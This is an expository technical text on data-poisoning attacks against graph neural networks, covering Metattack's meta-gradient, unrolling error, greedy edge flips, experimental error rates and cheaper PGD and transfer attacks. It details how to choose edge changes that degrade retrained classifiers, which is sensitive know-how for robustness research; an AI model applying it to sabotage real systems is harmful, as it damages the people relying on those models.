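The final $g_0$ is the meta-gradient. The vector $p_t$ has one entry per weight and $g_t$ has one per entry of the graph, so neither is large. The Hessian would have 406 million entries on Cora-ML, but the attacker never has to construct it because the method uses only its product with $p_{t+1}$. This product is the gradient of the scalar $p_{t+1}^\top \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$, with $p_{t+1}$ held constant.

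This is reverse-mode automatic differentiation, the method normally used to compute gradients when training neural networks. Because $H_t$ and $C_t$ depend on $\theta_t$, the attacker has to store the weights from every step until the backward pass reaches them. Mehmood, Knoll and Ochs (2026), in *Understanding the Curse of Unrolling*, contrast it with forward mode, which updates $J_t$ alongside training and stores no history. They put the computation for a reverse step at three to four times that of the training step it differentiates. A forward step takes only two to two and a half times as much computation as the training step, but it follows one direction of change at a time, so a graph attacker would need a separate pass for each of the four million pairs.

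### One weight and one edge

A model with a single weight $\theta$ shows how the training term behaves. A labelled node has the label 1 and, after propagation, the feature $x = 1 - a$, where $a$ is the weight of an edge the attacker could insert. As $a$ goes from 0 to 1, the neighbour at the other end cancels more of the node's own feature. The training loss is $\tfrac12(\theta x - 1)^2$. A test node elsewhere in the graph has the constant feature 1, so its score is $\theta$. Its true class is positive, so the attacker wants to lower the score.

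Training starts at $\theta = 0$ with a step size of 0.5:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - 0.5\,x(\theta_t x - 1).$$

On the clean graph, $a = 0$ and $x = 1$. The Hessian is then 1, the mixed derivative is $1 - 2\theta_t$, and the recursion for the derivative becomes

$$J_{t+1} = 0.5\,J_t - 0.5\,(1 - 2\theta_t).$$

| Training steps | Weight and test score $\theta_T$ | Derivative $d\theta_T/da$ | Derivative with the weight held fixed |
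|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.875 | +0.125 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.938 | +0.438 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.999 | +0.979 | 0 |
| Limit | 1 | +1 | 0 |

The edge seems to lower the test score after one or two training steps and to raise it after three or more, because a smaller $x$ has two opposing effects. It makes the training gradient smaller, so $\theta$ grows more slowly at first. It also raises the value of $\theta$ that fits the label exactly, $1/x$, so $\theta$ ends up higher if training continues long enough. The mixed derivative changes sign when $\theta_t$ passes 0.5. With three steps, the first contributes −0.125 to the final derivative, the second contributes nothing and the third contributes +0.25.

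The test node's score does not contain $a$ explicitly, so the edge affects the score only through training. An attacker who holds the weight fixed therefore gets a derivative of zero for every length of training, and the edge looks harmless.

### How long to unroll

For any number of steps, the derivative in this example is

$$\frac{d\theta_T}{da} = 1 - \frac{2T+1}{2^T}.$$

The derivative's distance from its limit of +1 is 1 before training starts, then 1.5, 1.25 and 0.875 after one, two and three steps. The weight gets closer to its limit with every step, but its derivative first moves further away. *The Curse of Unrolling* (Scieur, Gidel and colleagues, 2022) named this effect and analysed it for quadratic training losses. Its bound on the error after $t$ steps of gradient descent is the product of a factor that shrinks exponentially and one that grows linearly with $t$. For the one-weight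 example, the bound is $(t + \tfrac12)/2^{t-1}$, exactly the error above.

The length of this early phase depends on the step size. With large steps, gradient descent reaches the minimum sooner, but the error in the derivative can grow for a number of steps comparable to the condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the loss. Smaller steps make this growth milder but slow convergence. Scieur and colleagues observed both phases when they fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to a breast-cancer dataset.

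Mehmood and colleagues extended the analysis beyond quadratic losses, to training procedures in which every step brings any two sets of weights closer together. They trace the error to the early steps, where the second derivatives come from weights that are still far from the solution. One remedy is to leave those steps out of the backward pass. In the one-weight example, an attacker who trains for ten steps before starting to differentiate gets derivatives of about 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, with no change of sign. Leaving out early steps also saves memory and time. One of their examples assumes that a derivative step takes three times as much computation as a training step. Training for 500 steps and differentiating all of them then takes as much computation as training for 800 and differentiating only the last 400. Another remedy is a warm start, which begins training from the weights that fitted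 the previous, slightly different problem.

Metattack draws new random weights before every flip instead of using a warm start. Whether this harms the attack is less clear than the theory suggests. Both analyses measure the error against the derivative of a unique minimiser, which the surrogate on Cora-ML lacks because it has far more weights than labelled nodes. The attacker wants the derivative of the victim's own training run, which also starts from random weights and may stop early. The most useful number of steps is therefore close to the victim's, regardless of the derivative at the minimum.

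Experiments with different numbers of unrolled training steps were inconclusive. Zügner and Günnemann normally unrolled 100 steps. Unrolling 10 instead did more damage to GCNs on Cora-ML but less on Citeseer and PolBlogs.

### One flip at a time

With a meta-gradient in hand, the obvious move is to change the whole matrix by a small step in its direction. That would give almost every pair of nodes a fractional edge. Cora-ML has 15,962 nonzero entries, and after one such step it would have nearly 7.9 million. As Zügner and Günnemann put it on their 2019 conference poster, they relax the graph's discreteness to get gradients but still make discrete changes. The attack with pseudo-labels, Meta-Self, runs as follows:

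1. Train the surrogate on the clean graph and record its predicted class for every unlabelled node. These pseudo-labels stay the same for the rest of the attack.
2. Draw new random weights and train the surrogate for $T$ steps on the current graph, using only the real labels of the training nodes.
3. Compute the cross-entropy on the unlabelled nodes against their pseudo-labels, and go back through training to obtain its meta-gradient.
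4. Convert the meta-gradient into a score for every pair of nodes.
5. Flip the pair with the highest score among those that the constraints allow.
6. Return to step 2 until the graph differs from the original by $\Delta$ edges.

Meta-Train skips the first step and uses the loss on the labelled nodes in the third. The rest is identical.

The conversion in step 4 is needed because a positive derivative means different things for different pairs. If $u$ and $v$ are not connected, the only possible change is to raise $a_{uv}$ from 0 to 1, and a positive derivative means that this should increase the attack loss. If they are connected, the only possible change is to lower the entry from 1 to 0, so the sign has to be reversed. One formula covers both cases:

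$$S(u,v) = \nabla^{\text{meta}}_{uv}\,(1 - 2a_{uv}).$$

An unconnected pair with a derivative of +0.2 gets a score of 0.2. An existing edge with a derivative of −0.3 gets 0.3, so the attacker would rather delete that edge than connect the first pair. An existing edge with a derivative of +0.5 gets −0.5, because removing it would weaken the attack.

Zügner and Günnemann's signs are inconsistent. In the main text, they define the attack loss as the negative cross-entropy, to be minimised, but then pick the flip with the highest score. Taken literally, this rule would select the flip that helps the victim most. Their pseudocode computes the score from the positive cross-entropy, which makes sense.

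If the pair with the highest score would leave a node without edges or change the degree distribution too much, the attacker takes the highest-scoring pair that does neither. The same procedure works for binary node features, since the attacker can also flip an entry of $X$ between 0 and 1. For continuous features, the attacker would also have to choose a step size.

The surrogate trains by gradient descent with momentum, where each update retains part of the previous one. Momentum adds a vector to the forward and backward passes but does not otherwise change the derivation. DeepRobust, a software library of graph attacks and defences, uses 100 steps, a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9 by default. It also sets a parameter $\lambda$ to 0.5, which gives the training loss and the pseudo-label loss equal weight, so the library's default Metattack is a mixture of Meta-Train and Meta-Self.

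### Leaving out the second derivatives

The training term accounts for most of the difficulty, and Zügner and Günnemann tried two ways to avoid it. The first-order approximation, which they took from work on meta-learning, treats the trained weights as constants and retains only the direct term:

$$\nabla^{\text{meta}} \approx \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}}{\partial A'}(A', \theta_T).$$

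The attacker still retrains after every flip, so the weights reflect the changes already made, but the choice of the next flip does not account for how the weights will change in response. In the paper's tests, this attack did little harm to GCNs.

For Meta-Train, the approximation becomes exact if training reaches a minimum. The attack loss is the training loss, so its derivative with respect to the weights is zero at the minimum and the training term disappears. Differentiating through training can therefore help Meta-Train only when training stops before it converges. For Meta-Self, the approximation is not generally exact even at a minimum, because the weights that minimise the loss on the labelled nodes do not generally minimise it on the unlabelled ones.

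The other shortcut is a heuristic that sums direct terms over the whole training run:

$$\nabla^{\text{meta}} \approx \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[\lambda\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}}{\partial A'}(A',\theta_t) + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}}{\partial A'}(A',\theta_t)\right].$$

The attacker treats the weights as constants at every step, so no second derivatives appear and the attacker can discard $\theta_t$ after adding its gradient to the sum. The method is called A-Meta-Train when $\lambda = 1$, A-Meta-Self when $\lambda = 0$, and A-Meta-Both when $\lambda = 0.5$. The poster describes the same quantity as an average, which doesn't change the ranking of flips.

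The idea comes from a shortcut for few-shot learning, where the goal is to find starting weights from which a model learns new tasks quickly. The shortcut moves the starting weights towards the trained ones. Zügner and Günnemann concede that the sum has no direct connection to the meta-gradient formula, but they justify it on the grounds that it points in the direction in which the loss rose most steeply, on average over training. An edge with a high score would have made the nodes harder to classify at many stages of training, if the weights had stayed as they were at each stage.

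The table shows how these methods differ on the one-weight example. It gives the derivative of the attack loss with respect to the edge weight, with $-\theta$ in place of the pseudo-label loss. A positive value means the attacker should insert the edge.

| Method | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Self | +0.5 | +0.25 | −0.125 | −0.979 |
| First-order, pseudo-label loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
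| A-Meta-Self | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta-Train | +0.5 | +0.25 | +0.094 | below 0.001 |
| First-order, training loss | +0.25 | +0.188 | +0.109 | 0.001 |
| A-Meta-Train | +0.25 | +0.438 | +0.547 | +0.666 |

Like the first-order approximation, A-Meta-Self gives the edge a gradient of zero, because the edge never directly affects the test node's score and every term in the sum is therefore zero. Methods based on the training loss give it a nonzero gradient, because the edge changes the labelled node. With Meta-Train, this gradient shrinks as the model fits its single label more closely, whereas A-Meta-Train keeps the contributions from early steps, when the fit was still poor. In a real graph, an edge usually affects some unlabelled nodes directly, and a uniformly small gradient would do no harm because the attacker only compares pairs with one another. Still, the example suggests why the summed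 heuristic may work better with the training loss than with pseudo-labels alone. Zügner and Günnemann dropped A-Meta-Self from their main comparison because A-Meta-Both consistently did more damage.

### Time and memory

Every entry of the matrix needs a derivative at every training step, so choosing one flip takes $O(TN^2)$ time. The second derivatives do not change this order, because each product with the Hessian also takes $O(N^2)$ time. The attack needs $O(N^2)$ memory for the gradient over all pairs and $O(T|\theta|)$ for the weights saved from every step, where $|\theta|$ is the number of weights. The summed heuristic takes a similar amount of time but only $O(N^2)$ memory.

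The following figures apply these formulas to the linearised GCN with 100 training steps and a 5% budget.

| Graph | Entries in the adjacency matrix | Weights | Weights saved over 100 steps | Training steps for the whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 7.9 million | 20,153 | 2.0 million | 39,900 |
| Citeseer | 4.5 million | 22,218 | 2.2 million | 18,800 |
| PubMed | 389 million | 1,500 | 0.15 million | 221,600 |

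By this count, the matrix takes up more memory than the saved weights on all three graphs, and on PubMed the saved weights add little to the total. Zügner and Günnemann nevertheless report PubMed results only for the heuristic, with 30 training steps instead of 100. Part of the reason may be that software also stores intermediate results for the backward pass, which the formula leaves out. Running time may be another reason, since a full attack on PubMed takes about 270 times as many operations as one on Cora-ML. Each flip takes 49 times as many operations, and a 5% budget allows more than five times as many flips.

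At one second per training run, retraining for every candidate flip on Cora-ML would take 50 years. Metattack needs only 399 training runs, each with a backward pass, so it would finish in under half an hour even if the backward pass took three times as long as training. Even so, *Everything Perturbed All at Once* (2023) calls retraining the surrogate from scratch for every edge unrealistic for large datasets. Zügner and Günnemann themselves suggested computing gradients only for a preselected set of promising node pairs, but left that to future work.

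### Errors in the gradient and in the greedy search

Like any gradient, the meta-gradient can poorly estimate the effect of a whole flip, and the one-weight example shows how large the error can be. Fully inserting the edge sets $x$ to 0, so the training gradient is zero at every step and $\theta$ stays at its starting value of 0. The test score therefore drops by 0.5 if the model trains for one step, by 0.75 for two and by 0.875 for three, and the drop approaches 1 as the number of steps grows.

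The derivative predicts the drop exactly for one step. For two steps it gives −0.25, but the true change is −0.75, and from three steps onwards it has the wrong sign. In the limit it predicts that the score rises by 1, but the score falls by 1. Unrolling for longer, or leaving out the early steps as Mehmood and colleagues recommend, brings the derivative closer to its true value at $a = 0$ but makes it worse at predicting the effect of the flip. A more accurate meta-gradient therefore does not guarantee a better attack.

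This example is extreme because one edge wipes out the only training feature. A labelled node in a citation graph usually has several neighbours and many words, so a single edge changes its features less. The attacker also needs only the ranking of the pairs, so errors matter only if they push a poor pair to the top. But taking the maximum over millions of scores favours pairs whose effect the gradient overestimates.

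Metattack's pseudocode does not check whether a flip raised the attack loss. The next iteration retrains the surrogate on the changed graph, so the attacker could compare the new loss with the previous one and reverse a flip that lowered it. This comparison would be noisy, because each training run starts from different random weights. The same randomness affects the scores, so the top pair may depend on the starting weights when several pairs have similar scores.

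Even with exact scores, choosing the best flip at each step may not give the best set of flips. Suppose one flip raises the attack loss by 3 on its own and two others raise it by 2 each, but those two together raise it by 8. An attacker with a budget of two who always takes the best single flip will start with the first and may reach a total of only 5. Such combinations can arise in a GCN because a new edge changes which nodes lie within two steps of each other, and therefore changes the effect of the next edge. Using cross-entropy as the attack loss reduces the problem somewhat, because it rises as a node moves closer to the wrong class, even before the node's prediction changes.

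Metattack could in principle undo an earlier flip, since its pseudocode does not forbid flipping a pair back. Doing so would free up one flip, because the budget counts differences from the clean graph. However, Metattack reverses a flip only if that single reversal has the highest score of all pairs. It cannot exchange several flips for a better combination, which is one motivation for later attacks that adjust all edges together before choosing a discrete graph.

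An experiment with node features suggests that these weaknesses may have some effect in practice. An attacker who may change both features and edges can still choose to change only edges, so an optimal combined attack with the same total number of changes could not do worse than an edge-only attack. On Citeseer, with a 10% budget, GCNs misclassified 37.2% of the unlabelled nodes after the combined attack and 38.6% after the edge-only attack. Zügner and Günnemann attribute the gap to counting both kinds of change equally against the budget, although changing an edge probably has more effect than changing a feature. But with reliable scores, the attacker would have chosen the edge whenever it did more harm. The comparison is only weak evidence against the scores or the greedy search, because each figure has an uncertainty of about one point, which leaves the difference too small to rule out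 chance, and because the best flip for the surrogate may not be the best for the retrained GCN.

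## What the 2019 attack did to retrained models

Metattack chooses flips by their estimated effect on a surrogate, but the attacker wants to lower the accuracy of a victim trained from scratch on the poisoned graph. Zügner and Günnemann measured that accuracy in 2019 on Cora-ML, Citeseer and PolBlogs. They labelled 10% of the nodes and used five splits with ten training runs each, so each reported error rate is an average over 50 training runs on only five poisoned graphs. The uncertainties are 95% confidence intervals for that average.

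### Victims and competing attacks

Of the three victim models, the GCN is the most like the linearised surrogate. Column Networks, a model from 2017, also pass information along edges but have a different architecture. The third victim, a logistic regression on DeepWalk embeddings, uses neither node features nor graph convolutions, so it is the hardest test of whether the damage carries over to other models.

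The simplest competing attack is DICE, short for "delete internally, connect externally". For each flip, it randomly chooses between deleting an edge within a class and inserting one between two classes. It needs the true labels of all nodes, so it has more information than Metattack. The other two competing attacks are the first-order approximation and Nettack. Nettack gets a random target for each flip, and it finished in time only on Citeseer. All attacks had to pass the test on the degree distribution.

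### Error rates at a 5% budget

The table shows the percentage of unlabelled nodes that each victim misclassified. CN stands for Column Networks and DW for DeepWalk.

| Attack | Cora-ML GCN | Cora-ML CN | Cora-ML DW | Citeseer GCN | Citeseer CN | Citeseer DW | PolBlogs GCN | PolBlogs CN | PolBlogs DW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 17.3 | 20.3 | 28.5 | 28.3 | 34.8 | 6.4 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
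| DICE | 18.0 | 18.0 | 22.8 | 28.9 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 10.2 |
| First-order | 17.2 | 17.6 | 20.7 | 28.3 | 28.4 | 34.0 | 7.8 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| Nettack | – | – | – | 31.9 | 30.2 | 41.2 | – | – | – |
| A-Meta-Train | 21.8 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 31.9 | 30.1 | 32.7 | 11.9 | 12.9 | 5.8 |
| A-Meta-Both | 20.7 | 19.0 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 28.7 | 34.4 | 19.8 | 16.5 | 21.5 |
| Meta-Train | 22.0 | 21.7 | 26.1 | 30.3 | 29.0 | 36.0 | 16.3 | 18.7 | 14.5 |
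| Meta-Self | 24.5 | 20.3 | 28.1 | 34.6 | 32.2 | 34.6 | 22.5 | 17.9 | 59.0 |
| Meta-Self with true labels | 21.0 | 21.6 | 27.8 | 34.2 | 32.9 | 36.1 | 25.6 | 19.1 | 52.3 |

Meta-Self raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML from 16.6% to 24.5%, compared with 18.0% for DICE and 17.2% for the first-order attack. The 7.9-point increase means about 200 more misclassified papers for 399 flips, or one for every two flips. DICE caused about 35 more misclassifications with the same number of flips. *Surrogate as Teacher* (Peng and Xu, 2026) re-measured Meta-Self on Cora-ML and reported that it raised the GCN's error by about 5 points.

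Among the attacks without access to the hidden labels, Meta-Self had the best average rank over the nine pairs of victim model and dataset, but its effect varied widely between models. Column Networks lost only 3 points of accuracy on Cora-ML. DeepWalk's misclassification rate on Citeseer was 34.6%, against 34.8% on the clean graph, although DICE and Nettack both raised it.

DeepWalk's 59.0% error rate on PolBlogs is worse than guessing, because the graph has only two classes. With Meta-Train and a 10% budget, the error rate reached 73.7%. Swapping the two predicted classes would make that classifier right 73.7% of the time, so the embeddings still contain information about the classes, but the logistic regression has learned to assign the classes in reverse. The attack may have caused this by surrounding labelled blogs with blogs from the other political camp.

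Second derivatives gave a real but modest advantage. Against GCNs, Meta-Self beat the better of the two summed heuristics, which treat the weights as constants at every step, by 2.7 points on each of the three graphs. Nettack also uses fixed weights, and on Citeseer it did more damage to the GCN than Meta-Train did. The first-order attack's failure therefore does not show that an attack without second derivatives has to fail.

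Differences of a point or two between attacks deserve caution. In Zügner and Günnemann's experiments, A-Meta-Both with a 5% budget reaches 22.5% against the GCN on Cora-ML in the comparison of heuristics, but 20.7% in the main comparison. The stated uncertainties of 0.6 and 0.4 points are too small to explain this gap, which suggests that they understate the variation between repeated experiments.

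On PubMed, Zügner and Günnemann report results for only one version of their attack, the summed heuristic A-Meta-Self. It raised the GCN's error from 13.8% to 16.4%, while DICE raised it to 15.3%. Against Column Networks, A-Meta-Self did no better than DICE.

### Budgets of 1% and 10%

The next table gives the change in the GCN's error, in percentage points, compared with the clean graph.

| Graph and attack | 1% of edges | 5% of edges | 10% of edges |
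|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML, Meta-Self | +0.4 | +7.9 | +17.9 |
| Cora-ML, Meta-Train | −0.4 | +5.4 | +20.7 |
| Cora-ML, DICE | 0.0 | +1.4 | +2.9 |
| Citeseer, Meta-Self | +0.7 | +6.1 | +10.1 |
| Citeseer, Meta-Train | −0.2 | +1.8 | +3.3 |
| Citeseer, DICE | −0.1 | +0.4 | +1.2 |
| PolBlogs, Meta-Self | +5.0 | +16.1 | +19.7 |
| PolBlogs, Meta-Train | +3.0 | +9.9 | +22.3 |
| PolBlogs, DICE | +1.3 | +4.8 | +8.0 |

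With a budget of 1% of the edges, which allows 80 flips on Cora-ML and 38 on Citeseer, neither version of Metattack had a clear effect on the GCN. On Cora-ML, later flips did more damage than the first ones, as one would expect if many nodes need several flips nearby before their predictions change. Meta-Self showed the opposite pattern on PolBlogs, where the first 1% of edges lowered accuracy by 5 points and the last 5% lowered it by only 3.6. PolBlogs has no node features, so its classifiers can use only the edges, which may be why even a small attack hurts them.

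Meta-Self lowered the GCN's accuracy to below 50% by changing 25% of Cora-ML's edges. That is nearly 2,000 edge flips in a graph of 2,810 papers, so the result is weak evidence about attacks meant to go unnoticed.

Zügner and Günnemann also compared the poisoned models with a logistic regression that uses the words in each paper but not the citations. On the clean Citeseer graph, the GCN and Column Networks were both more accurate than this baseline. After Meta-Self had changed 5% of the edges, both were less accurate than the baseline.

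The attack did not have to do much damage on Citeseer to push the models below a baseline that ignores the graph, because the citations add little accuracy to begin with. The GCN's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 65.4% and that of Column Networks from 71.7% to 67.8%. The baseline must therefore lie between 67.8% and 71.5%, so the clean graph added at most 3.7 points to the GCN's accuracy. On a graph where the edges matter more, an attack has to lower accuracy much further to push a model below the baseline.

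### Clean weights on a poisoned graph

The flips could reduce accuracy directly, by changing the neighbourhoods of the test nodes, or indirectly, by making training produce worse weights. The overall error does not separate these effects, so Zügner and Günnemann trained one set of weights on the clean Cora-ML graph and another on a version in which their attack had changed 25% of the edges, then tested both sets on both graphs. The table shows the resulting accuracies.

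| | Weights from the clean graph | Weights from the poisoned graph |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions on the clean graph | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Predictions on the poisoned graph | 0.83 | 0.49 |

The full effect of the attack is a 36-point loss in accuracy, from the top left of the table to the bottom right. Accuracy falls by only 2 points if the victim model keeps its clean weights and is tested on the poisoned graph. A model trained on the poisoned graph loses 33 points even when it is tested on the clean one. Restoring the original edges after training therefore recovers only 3 of the 36 points, so a defender who discovers the attack after training has to retrain the model.

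Nearly all the damage comes through the training term of the meta-gradient. In an evasion test, which corresponds to the left column, the poisoned graph would have appeared almost harmless. Mujkanovic and colleagues point out that an attacker can reuse an evasion attack for poisoning, but here the poisoning attack clearly failed as an evasion attack.

The 1,995 flips can ruin training yet hardly affect predictions made with clean weights, possibly because so few papers are labelled. All the weights depend on how well the model fits Cora-ML's 281 labelled papers. If every flip involved one labelled and one unlabelled paper, the labelled papers would average about seven changed edges each, more than the 5.7 neighbours that a typical paper has. The model would then learn to associate a class with the words of unrelated papers. The 2,529 unlabelled papers would average less than one changed edge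 each, which a model with good weights can usually tolerate.

The experiment covers only one graph, at five times the main budget, and Zügner and Günnemann give no uncertainties for it. It also tests only the edges that this attack chose. An attacker who optimised the graph against fixed weights would pick other edges, which could do much more direct damage.

### True labels, shorter training and the choice of loss

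A better approximation of the bilevel problem did not always give a stronger attack. At a 5% budget, using the true test labels instead of pseudo-labels weakened the attack against the GCN on Cora-ML. Across all nine combinations of graph and victim model at that budget, the true labels strengthened the attack in five and weakened it in four. At a 10% budget, they strengthened it in all nine, in six of them by more than the combined uncertainties, so pseudo-labels are not better in general.

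Unrolling fewer training steps made Meta-Self stronger on Cora-ML but weaker on Citeseer and PolBlogs. With 10 steps, the attack raised the GCN's error on Cora-ML to 29.7%, five points more than with 100. The error reached 29.9% instead of 34.6% on Citeseer, and 17.4% instead of 22.5% on PolBlogs.

Zügner and Günnemann conclude that using only ten training steps can significantly weaken the attack across models and datasets, but their results show this for all three victims only on PolBlogs. On Citeseer, the ten-step attack harmed Column Networks about as much as the attack with longer training. It also raised DeepWalk's error to 45.6%, which no other attack matched on that graph, even when allowed to change 10% of the edges. DeepWalk does not train weights like the surrogate's, so a better match between the attacker's training run and the victim's cannot explain this result. The flips chosen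 after short training must damage the graph in a more general way, but the experiments do not show how.

The ranking of the two attack losses also depends on the budget. Averaged over all graphs and victims, Meta-Self leads at budgets of 1% and 5%, and Meta-Train is slightly ahead at 10%. Meta-Train also overtakes Meta-Self at 10% against the GCN on Cora-ML, but Meta-Self is stronger at every budget against the GCN on Citeseer. These results don't clearly favor either loss for an attacker who has to pick one in advance.

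### Which edges the attack chose

About 80% of Meta-Self's flips on Cora-ML were insertions:

| | Same class | Different classes |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted edges | 15.3% | 3.9% |
| Inserted edges | 9.4% | 71.4% |

Most of the flips reduce homophily. Of the attack's insertions, 88% joined nodes of different classes, but random insertions would produce nearly the same share, since 86% of all node pairs belong to different classes in a graph with seven classes of equal size. DICE reduces homophily with every flip and still does far less damage, so Zügner and Günnemann conclude that the classes alone cannot explain the attack's strength. The comparison is not exact because DICE also deletes edges more often, but the gap between 18.0% and 24.5% is large.

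None of three structural measures clearly separated the inserted edges from the original ones: the distance between the two nodes before the edge was added, the number of edges each node had, and the edge's betweenness centrality, which measures how many shortest paths in the graph run along it. The attack was slightly more likely to connect nodes that were far apart and nodes that had few edges. The second tendency makes sense for a GCN, because a new neighbour gets more weight at a node that has few others.

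*Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) reports a clearer difference. At a 10% budget, the edges Metattack flips have markedly higher average centrality, including betweenness, than unperturbed edges. The two findings are compatible, since averages can differ while the distributions overlap too much for a defender to pick out individual edges. In 2019, Zügner and Günnemann left open why these edges are so harmful.

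### An attacker who sees only part of the graph

In the main experiments, the attacker sees every node and edge. To test a weaker attacker, Zügner and Günnemann started from the labelled nodes and added randomly chosen neighbours until they had 30% of all nodes, or 843 papers on Cora-ML. They ran the attack on this subgraph, copied the flips into the full graph and trained the victim models there. The following error rates are for 10% changes.

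| Attack | Cora-ML GCN | Cora-ML CN | Citeseer GCN | Citeseer CN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.6 | 17.3 | 28.5 | 28.3 |
| Meta-gradient, partial graph | 21.2 | 20.8 | 28.7 | 31.4 |
| Summed heuristic, partial graph | 21.4 | 22.4 | 30.9 | 31.4 |
| Meta-Self, full graph | 34.5 | 22.9 | 38.6 | 35.3 |

The meta-gradient version of the partial attack had no measurable effect on the GCN on Citeseer, although Zügner and Günnemann describe the partial attacks as consistently harmful. On Cora-ML it did about a quarter of the damage that Meta-Self does with the full graph. The summed heuristic did at least as well as the meta-gradient in all four columns, and against Column Networks on Cora-ML it came within half a point of the full attack. The restriction is also milder than the 30% suggests, because the subgraph contains every node whose label the victim trains on, and the weight-swap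 experiment indicates that most of the damage comes from corrupting the training.

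## Cheaper ways round the training problem: fixed weights, alternating steps and one-step retraining, 2019–2023

Metattack trains a model and differentiates through the training run for every flip. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers tried to reduce this computation by keeping the weights fixed while choosing the flips, updating the graph and the weights in turns, or replacing each training run with a single step.

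### Fixed weights first, training afterwards

The simplest shortcut is to choose the flips against a model whose weights were trained on the clean graph and stay fixed, then let the victim model train on the perturbed graph. Nettack already used this approach for single nodes. Mujkanovic and colleagues describe this transfer from evasion to poisoning as one of two general strategies. The other is to attack training directly, for example by unrolling it.

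In Zügner and Günnemann's weight-swap experiment, the flips did nearly all their damage through training, but they had been selected with Metattack to do so. An attacker using fixed weights chooses flips that directly harm predictions on the test nodes. These flips remain in the graph when the victim trains on it, so the harm persists unless the new weights offset it.

### Projected gradient descent on edge flips

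With fixed weights, the attacker still has to choose a few hundred flips from millions of candidates. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Topology Attack and Defense for Graph Neural Networks*, proposed adjusting all the candidates together. They give every pair of nodes a variable $s_{uv}$, which is 1 if the attacker flips the pair and 0 otherwise. The changed graph is then

$$a'_{uv} = a_{uv} + (1-2a_{uv})\,s_{uv},$$

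so that $s_{uv}=1$ inserts a missing edge or deletes an existing one. During the optimisation, they let $s_{uv}$ take any value from 0 to 1 and treat it as the probability of making the flip.

The method is projected gradient descent (PGD). Each iteration moves all the variables a small step in the direction that raises the attack loss, with the weights held fixed. The step may push some variables outside the range from 0 to 1 or make their sum exceed the budget $\Delta$. The attacker therefore replaces the result with the closest point that satisfies both limits. If $r_i$ is the value of variable $i$ after the gradient step, this projection is

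$$s_i = \min\left(1, \max(0,\; r_i - \mu)\right).$$

$\mu$ is zero if clipping the values to the allowed range already brings their sum within the budget $\Delta$. Otherwise, $\mu$ is the positive number that makes the sum equal to $\Delta$.

Suppose there are five candidate flips and a budget of two:

| Candidate flip | After the gradient step | Clipped | Reduced by 0.2, then clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
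| 1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sum | | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Clipping alone leaves a sum of 2.6, which is over the budget. Subtracting a small $\mu$ lowers the second, third and fourth values by $\mu$ each but leaves the first at 1, because $1.4 - \mu$ is still clipped to 1. The sum is therefore $2.6 - 3\mu$, which equals 2 when $\mu = 0.2$, and the fourth candidate drops to zero. Multiplying all the clipped values by 2/2.6 instead would have left the fourth candidate with a small probability. Subtraction removes weak candidates, although a later gradient step can bring them back.

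When there are millions of variables, Xu and colleagues find $\mu$ by bisection, which repeatedly halves an interval known to contain it. In the example, their starting interval runs from −1.3 to 1.4, and 12 halvings locate $\mu$ to within 0.001.

After the last iteration, the attacker has to turn the probabilities into actual flips. Xu and colleagues draw 20 random graphs, discard those that exceed the budget and keep the most damaging of the rest. If the values in the last column were final, a draw would always include flip 1. It would include flips 1 and 2 but not 3 with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and all three with probability 0.21, which is one flip over the budget. The projection enforces the budget only on average, so in a larger problem up to about half of the draws can exceed it. Mujkanovic and colleagues instead draw 100 graphs that all stay within the budget.

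An edge with weight 0.5 also differs from an edge that exists half the time. In the four-node example, node a had a value of 1 without the edge a–c and 0.41 with it, an average of 0.70. If the edge has weight 0.5, the formula gives 0.65. A fractional graph can therefore look more harmful than the graphs the attacker samples from it. Mujkanovic and colleagues call this gap and memory use the two biggest drawbacks of PGD.

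PGD has an advantage over a greedy search because it can lower the probability of a flip that looked good early on. Xu and colleagues compared it with a greedy version of Meta-Self that never retrains, so both attacks used fixed weights. They used 140 labelled nodes in Cora, 120 in Citeseer and a budget of 5%. On Cora, the greedy attack raised the GCN's error from 18.2% to 25.2%, and PGD raised it to 28.0%. On Citeseer, the error rose from 28.9% to 34.6% with the greedy attack and to 36.0% with PGD. Replacing the cross-entropy with a margin (the gap between the probabilities of the correct class and the best wrong class) made little difference on Cora and raised the error on Citeseer to 37.1%.

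### Does the damage survive retraining?

Xu and colleagues tested these PGD graphs only on the fixed model, so their results do not show what happens when a victim model trains on them. Mujkanovic and colleagues tested this in 2022 on Cora-ML and Citeseer, with an ordinary GCN and seven defended models. They ran PGD for 200 iterations with fixed weights, trained the models on the resulting graphs, and compared the results with those of attacks that unroll training.

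Mujkanovic and colleagues call transfer, which ignores training, surprisingly strong. Attacks that unroll training almost always did more damage, but the margin depended on how the attacker trained the surrogate. Metattack was among the strongest attacks when the attacker trained its surrogate by plain gradient descent, but it did less damage than transfer when the attacker used Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight.

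The transfer attack needs one training run on the clean graph and 200 gradient steps on the flips, regardless of the budget. Metattack needs 399 training runs for a 5% budget on Cora-ML. Transfer is a reasonable choice for an attacker who can do only a few training runs, and a defender can use it as an initial test that takes little compute.

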